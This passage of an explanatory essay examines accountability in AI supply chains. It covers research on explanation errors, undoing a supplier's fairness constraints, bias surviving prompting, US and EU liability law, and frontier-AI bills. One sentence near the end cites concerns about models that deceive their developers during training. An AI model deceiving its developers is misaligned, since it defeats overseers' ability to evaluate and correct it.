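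Liu and colleagues also cut the cost of explanations by computing them on a cheap model and using them for an expensive one, after checking that the two models gave the same answer and behaved similarly on the task. These explanations were over 90% as faithful as those computed on the expensive model, at about 11% of the cost. They tested single models, so it is unclear how well the method works for a whole chain.

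The cost of rerunning the chain is therefore a weak argument for Theorem 1's relevance to most hiring decisions. The theorem matters more when the developer can't rerun the chain, for instance because a background-check company sends a finished score based on records the developer never sees. Even a perfect end-to-end explanation shows only which parts of an application affected the result, not which supplier's model was responsible.

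### Undoing a supplier's choice

In their other case study, Hopkins and colleagues examined a base model whose maker builds in a fairness constraint that its customers may not want. For example, the maker might train the model so that sex has hardly any effect on its predictions. The developer of a medical app may need to reverse this, because sex affects the risk of many diseases.

They assume that a base model turns each input into a set of features and predicts with a weighted sum of them. Fine-tuning keeps the features and learns new weights, $\mathbf{r}$. Let $\varepsilon_p$ be the largest effect that sex still has on the base model's predictions, and $\varepsilon_v$ the same for the fine-tuned model. The app's developer also has an aim of its own, which is to keep the effect of some other attribute, say income, below $\eta_v$. Theorem 2 then gives

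$$\frac{\varepsilon_v}{\varepsilon_p}\, C_5 \le \|\mathbf{r}\| \le \eta_v\, C_6.$$

The developer can undo the constraint, but only with large weights, because the features contain so little information about sex. Large weights also magnify the effect of income, which the developer wants to limit, so the weights can't be too large. With invented constants $C_5 = 1$ and $C_6 = 10$, raising the effect of sex from 0.1 to 0.5 requires weights of at least 5, and the developer has to tolerate an income effect of 0.5. If the supplier had left an effect of only 0.05, the minimum weight and the income effect would both double.

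The conflict isn't inevitable. $C_5$ and $C_6$ depend on the direction of the new weights as well as on the features, and a developer with many features might find a direction that restores the effect of sex without magnifying the effect of income. Experiments are needed to find out how often developers run into the conflict.

Hopkins and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The model has to classify each bird as a land bird or a water bird. The background serves as the sensitive attribute because it shouldn't affect the answer but is correlated with it. Water birds on water make up 40% of the pictures, and the other three combinations make up 20% each.

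They used ResNet18, a small image model, and three definitions of fairness:

- Demographic parity requires the model to answer "water bird" equally often for both backgrounds.
- Equalised false positive rates require it to mistake land birds for water birds equally often.
- Equalised odds add the requirement that it recognise real water birds equally often.

During training, a penalty for unfairness pushed each model towards one of these goals. The researchers varied its strength from 0 (no penalty) to 25.6, for both the base models and the fine-tuned ones, and trained over 10,000 models in total.

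For every upstream setting, some fine-tuned models reversed the supplier's choice. But the stronger the upstream penalty, the more accuracy the downstream developer had to give up to reach a given level of fairness. The supplier's definition of fairness affected this trade-off more than the developer's own did. Choosing the same definition as the supplier brought no consistent benefit.

Part of the effect may have little to do with fairness, because a penalty of 25.6 can dominate a model's training and leave it with worse features for any purpose. Comparing the results with base models that were equally weak for some other reason would have helped to settle this. The researchers also fine-tuned only the last layer, as in the theorem. A developer who retrains the whole model can rebuild the missing features, so the supplier's choice should restrict that developer less.

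### Do language models pass on their biases?

Hopkins and colleagues cite two papers from 2022 as evidence that downstream developers can undo upstream choices, although the papers' findings are quite different. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Hadi Salman, Mądry and colleagues found that biases in an image model can survive fine-tuning, even on data without the bias. In *Upstream mitigation is not all you need*, Ryan Steed and colleagues studied earlier language models and found that reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning did little to make the fine-tuned model fairer.

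Newer evidence on language models is closer to how companies now use them. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) point out that the earlier language-model studies mostly looked at fine-tuning, while many developers adapt a model just by giving it written instructions. They tested four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters on sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two people with different jobs. For each job, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female.

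The pattern of bias was almost the same before and after prompting, with a correlation of at least 0.94 for gender in every model. The correlation was weaker for some other traits, such as nationality (at least 0.42). Further training to follow instructions also left the pattern mostly intact. None of the prompts the researchers tried consistently reduced bias.

A high correlation means that the same jobs lean the same way, but the overall bias can still be much smaller. In the largest model, Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers asked it directly. The correlation is still the best support so far for Mądry's example of hiring tools that inherit a prejudice against one high school. It is also to be expected, since instructions don't change a model's parameters.

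There is also evidence that an upstream choice can hurt fine-tuning in ways unrelated to fairness. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, from different points in its training. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but 2 to 3% worse on several tests afterwards. Longer training caused the model to lose more of what it had learned during the same amount of fine-tuning. The researchers did not see this in a model with 7 billion parameters over the same range, and they leave open whether it would appear with more training. A supplier that chose between the two OLMo-1B versions using only its own tests would have released the one that performed worse after customers fine-tuned it.

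OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop existing customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs. Theorem 2 still applies to developers who fine-tune open-weight models. Developers who can only write instructions for someone else's model have even fewer ways to undo what its maker did.

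## Who is responsible, and what regulation should do

A developer who can't undo a supplier's choice may still have to answer for its consequences. Mądry asked Congress to imagine that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US anti-discrimination law at work, found a company's AI hiring policy discriminatory. The fault might lie with the employer, the company that sold the tool, the curator of its data or the developer of the base model. He asked who should be blamed and who should have to fix the problem, but did not answer either question.

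US law partly answers the question of blame. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable for a selection method that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended it to, unless the method is job-related and necessary for the business. Buying the method from someone else is not in itself a defence. But the employer cannot retrain the base model and can only overrule the tool or stop using it.

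The seller may be liable too. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Derek Mobley to sue Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let his age-discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling found Workday liable or settled whether suppliers further upstream could be.

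### Harm without carelessness

Mądry warned that AI systems may fail "despite everyone involved fulfilling their duty of care", meaning their legal duty to take reasonable precautions. He didn't explain how, but simple arithmetic can show how this could happen.

Suppose an employer buys a résumé filter from one company and a ranking tool from another. The filter lets through 60% of men and 51% of women. Of those who remain, the ranking tool selects 50% of the men and 42.5% of the women. Each tool selects women at 85% of the rate for men, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb under which a ratio below 80% suggests discrimination. Together, however, the tools select 30% of the men and about 21.7% of the women, a ratio of about 72%.

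The employer can discover the problem by counting whom it selects, but fixing it is harder. Either seller could bring the combined ratio up to 80% by raising its own from 85% to just over 94%. However, each can point out that its product already passes.

Mądry's warning matters much more in some areas of law than in others. A job applicant could still win under a rule like Title VII's, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. In a negligence case she might get nothing, because she would have to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care.

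### Who pays in the end

Contracts can shift the cost of a fault from the company that caused it to another. Cen and colleagues warned in their fourth blog post that powerful suppliers can push liability downstream through non-negotiable terms of service. Suppose a company that sells hiring software pays $50,000 a year for a base model, under a contract that caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. If a flaw in the model leads to a $2 million settlement with rejected applicants, the company can recover at most $50,000 from the supplier.

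The applicants never signed that contract, so it doesn't stop them from suing the supplier. But they would have to find out that the supplier exists and then prove that its model caused their rejection.

Courts do not always enforce such caps. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights in July 2024, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited its liability to single-digit millions. In 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, which could allow it to recover more than the cap. Such a claim would not work against a careful supplier whose update causes harm nobody foresaw, the situation Mądry described.

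### Three accounts of how responsibility gets lost

Mądry argues that AI components are not modular, so even careful and well-informed developers may be unable to tell which component caused a failure.

Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, trace the problem to how developers work. They interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often felt that the questions in ethics guidelines were not theirs to answer. An engineer who builds one module tends to leave its possible harms to people earlier or later in the chain. Cen and colleagues summarise the finding as people taking responsibility only for what they directly control. The 27 interviews can show how engineers reason, but not how common the attitude is.

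This is consistent with Mądry's argument. Engineers can divide their work into modules even if the resulting models don't behave like modules. The combination is worse than either problem alone because nobody is responsible for how the models interact.

*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) emphasises dependence and limited visibility. A company may know its direct suppliers but not their suppliers. The paper calls the limit of this visibility the company's "accountability horizon". A company that depends on a large supplier may also lack the power to demand more information about the chain.

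These accounts suggest different remedies. Requiring every supplier to disclose everything would remove the horizon, but it could still be impossible to separate the effects of two datasets on one model. A single company that owned the whole chain could see all the components and reverse any update, yet its teams might still treat harm as another team's problem. *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the conditions that defeat accountability into nine categories, and it likewise lists shared responsibility within an organisation, gaps between organisations and the inability to trace causes as separate themes.

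### A hospital with a faulty transcript

In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, which they wrote without Mądry, Hopkins and colleagues ask what the victims of such a failure could get. They distinguish four responses to harm:

- Recourse stops the harm.
- Repair corrects it and tries to return the victim to their earlier position.
- Reparation compensates the victim.
- Prevention acts before the harm happens.

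A response must be technically and legally achievable, and the parties whose cooperation it needs must either agree to it or face enough pressure to comply.

The researchers apply this to an invented case. A hospital uses a voice-to-text model to transcribe doctors' notes, a platform to store patients' records, and a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from those records. An update improves the voice-to-text model overall but makes it worse at recognizing certain medical terms spoken in some accents. The sepsis model then underestimates some patients' risk, and doctors respond too slowly. Several hospitals drop the sepsis model, although its developer changed nothing and may not know that the voice-to-text company exists.

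They then compare three ways of organising the market.

| Market | What helps the hospital | What gets in its way |
|---|---|---|
| One company supplies the whole chain and competes with others like it | The company can trace the fault and fix it internally | Leaving means replacing everything, and the company can blame the hospital |
| One company supplies both AI models, but the records platform is independent | The platform can notice changes in the models and their effects | The hospital may have to give up both models to get rid of one |
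| Many independent companies compete | The hospital can switch suppliers and bargain for refunds | A new sepsis model may rely on the same faulty transcripts |

No arrangement is best for all four responses. Competition gives the hospital the most bargaining power but may leave it with the least information about the cause. A hospital can switch suppliers and still have the same fault, which weakens the case for competition as the main remedy for dependence on suppliers.

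The study relies on reasoning, and its researchers say they did no interviews, surveys or fieldwork. Much of the comparison follows from how they define the markets. They also say liability can be proved when one company supplies everything, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that the hospital may not have enough information. The case is most useful as a list of points where a liability claim could stall.

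### What Mądry and his co-authors ask for

Mądry proposed no rule in his written statement to the House. He came closest when he asked whether everyone in the supply chain should have to meet specifications or communicate their design process. A few weeks later, in the first blog post, Cen, Mądry and colleagues expected the way companies were deploying AI to make "some existing AI policy efforts ineffective", a milder claim than his line about policies "destined for failure".

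He was just as cautious in person, according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, *Advances in AI* (2023). When Representative Gerald Connolly doubted that Congress would do better with AI than with social media, Mądry said he strongly believed in regulation but warned against rushing it. He wanted the government to begin by asking companies what their algorithms were meant to achieve and how anyone would know whether they achieved it. He also said the government couldn't "abdicate AI to the big tech". When Representative Kweisi Mfume asked him specifically about the supply chain, he explained its structure and risks but suggested no rule for it.

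Mądry had begun his leave at OpenAI by the time he testified to a Senate subcommittee in June 2023, and he noted that he was speaking only for himself. He spoke about fake content and manipulation and didn't mention supply chains. This time he made concrete proposals, including labels on AI-generated content and tools for proving where content came from. He also suggested borrowing from anti-money-laundering law by requiring providers of sufficiently capable AI to identify their clients, watch for suspicious activity and report it to the authorities.

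That last idea would regulate a link in the supply chain to protect the public from a supplier's customers. In March, he had mostly worried about the harm suppliers' faults could do to their customers and the public.

Mądry's co-authors were a little more specific when they wrote without him. In the fourth post, they told regulators to monitor how base-model suppliers set prices, allocate liability, update their models and favour some customers over others. All of these concern relationships between companies. Monitoring is a modest request, though, and they didn't say what should happen if a regulator found a problem. The next post was *Three proposals for regulating AI*.

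In their 2025 paper, Hopkins, Mądry and colleagues consider laws that require explanations of AI decisions. They conclude that if suppliers piece these explanations together model by model, either the chain has to be short or every supplier has to meet strict standards of accuracy. This conclusion is much weaker where it is practical for a company to query the whole chain directly.

### Laws that govern links and laws that govern one layer

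Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. They recommend asking which harm a law addresses and where it intervenes, rather than treating all of these laws as one category called "AI legislation". The question of where a law intervenes matters most for Mądry's argument.

The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating the chain itself. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models, the Act's term for base models, to give downstream developers documentation of what the models can and can't do, the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected that data. Providers must also document their methods for detecting bias, which is probably the information a company building a hiring tool would want most, but they only have to give it to regulators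 who request it. Article 53 also doesn't stop providers from changing their models, so it does little about dispersed control.

The Act treats hiring as a high-risk use and places most duties on the "provider" of the hiring system, usually the company that sells it. Under Article 25, someone else can become the provider. For example, an employer that starts using an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants has changed its purpose to a high-risk one, and so takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's maker must then give the employer information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The maker might therefore avoid this duty with one sentence in its terms of use, much as Cen and colleagues feared.

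Fine-tuning rarely makes a company responsible for the base model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, it normally does so only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations, far more than a typical hiring-software company could afford.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of important decisions that rely on high-risk AI. The employer, as the deployer, must provide the explanation, though it may know less about the models than anyone else in the chain. But the employer only has to explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't have to calculate how much each year of experience counted, so the errors that Hopkins and colleagues studied may not matter much.

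Most of these protections are not yet in effect. The high-risk rules, including Article 25, were due to take effect in August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it is doubtful that applicants can do much with it before December 2027.

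For physical injuries, the EU's new Product Liability Directive may do more. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured patient can claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product, without having to prove that either was careless, and companies can't exclude this liability by contract. A patient harmed by the faulty transcripts could use the directive, but a rejected job applicant couldn't, because it doesn't cover discrimination.

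The American laws on frontier models, the most powerful ones, are narrower.

| Law or bill | Who has the main duties | Does it govern links between companies? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Base-model providers | Yes, through information for downstream developers | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Whoever becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and its suppliers | Yes | Postponed to December 2027 |
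| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers | No, only between the deployer and the person affected | Depends on the high-risk rules |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products and components | Yes, through shared liability to injured people | Covers products sold from 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
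| SAFE AI Act | AI developers | Mostly no | Discussion draft in Congress |

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm from a base model that lowers some applicants' scores across the economy would not meet this definition. New York's law has a similar design and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Customers can read the published documents, but neither law entitles them to the information they need to build a safe product.

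The SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). This would help victims make claims against the developer as well as the company they dealt with. But "unintended actions" describes an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers better than it describes a model that ranks applicants unfairly, because ranking applicants is the model's assigned job.

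### The case for regulating uses

Many people would object that lawmakers don't need to regulate the chain, because they can regulate hiring, medicine and lending, and hold whoever uses AI there to the same standards as everyone else. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) considers rules for domestic applications broadly feasible and already under way, but thinks structural constraints weaken traditional regulation of frontier development.

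An advantage of the approach is that contracts could pass responsibility up the supply chain without a regulator having to map it. An employer liable for discrimination has a reason to demand tests and guarantees from the company that sells it a hiring tool, and that company has a reason to demand them from its suppliers.

Mądry's technical argument partly supports this view, because if nobody can predict how components will behave together, the finished product is the best place to look for faults. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) makes the related complaint that the EU AI Act and many US state proposals concentrate on tests before release rather than on what AI does in the real world.

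The weak point is that a small software company has little bargaining power with a supplier that offers everyone the same terms. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that the user may be unaware of a risk because a supplier keeps it confidential, because the supplier doesn't know about it either, or because it appears only when technologies interact. It proposes keeping the user primarily responsible but giving suppliers duties that match their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This seems better than holding only one layer responsible. In the hospital case, the voice-to-text company would have to announce its update, the sepsis company would have to check its predictions afterwards, and the hospital would still be responsible to its patients.

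Regulating uses also does little about dangers that exist before anyone has built a product. Carnegie Endowment (2025) mentions models that deceive their developers during training, and proposes rules for the companies that build the most advanced systems. It counts five to ten such companies in the United States. These dangers may be a good reason for laws like SB 53, but they are not the reason Mądry gives.

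### Small suppliers and open-weight models

Rules for suppliers cost small companies proportionally more. If documentation costs $200,000 a year, it takes 0.02% of revenue at a company that earns $1 billion and 20% at one that earns $1 million. Such rules could therefore reduce the number of suppliers and make customers more dependent on those that remain.

California and New York avoid this by reserving their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue threshold suits catastrophic risks, which for now come mostly from very expensive models, but it works less well for supply-chain harms because the company behind the faulty transcripts could be very small. A simple requirement to announce changes and disclose known weaknesses would cost such a company far less than a full safety framework.

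Developers of open-weight models often don't know who uses their work, so they couldn't follow Mądry's suggestion to the Senate and identify their clients. They also can't correct copies that others have already downloaded. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that policymakers consider how a developer releases an AI system when they allocate responsibility for harm. For instance, regulation could require a company that runs a model on its own servers to warn customers about updates, and a developer that publishes the parameters to disclose known flaws at release.

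The EU exempts open-source models from Article 53's documentation duties unless they are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". It presumes that risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of exempt models still have to publish a summary of the training data. The exemption is easier to defend for documentation of the model than for documentation of the data. Anyone can test a downloaded model for bias, but a hospital can't tell from the parameters alone whether its test records were in the training set, and the summary will seldom be detailed enough to show this.
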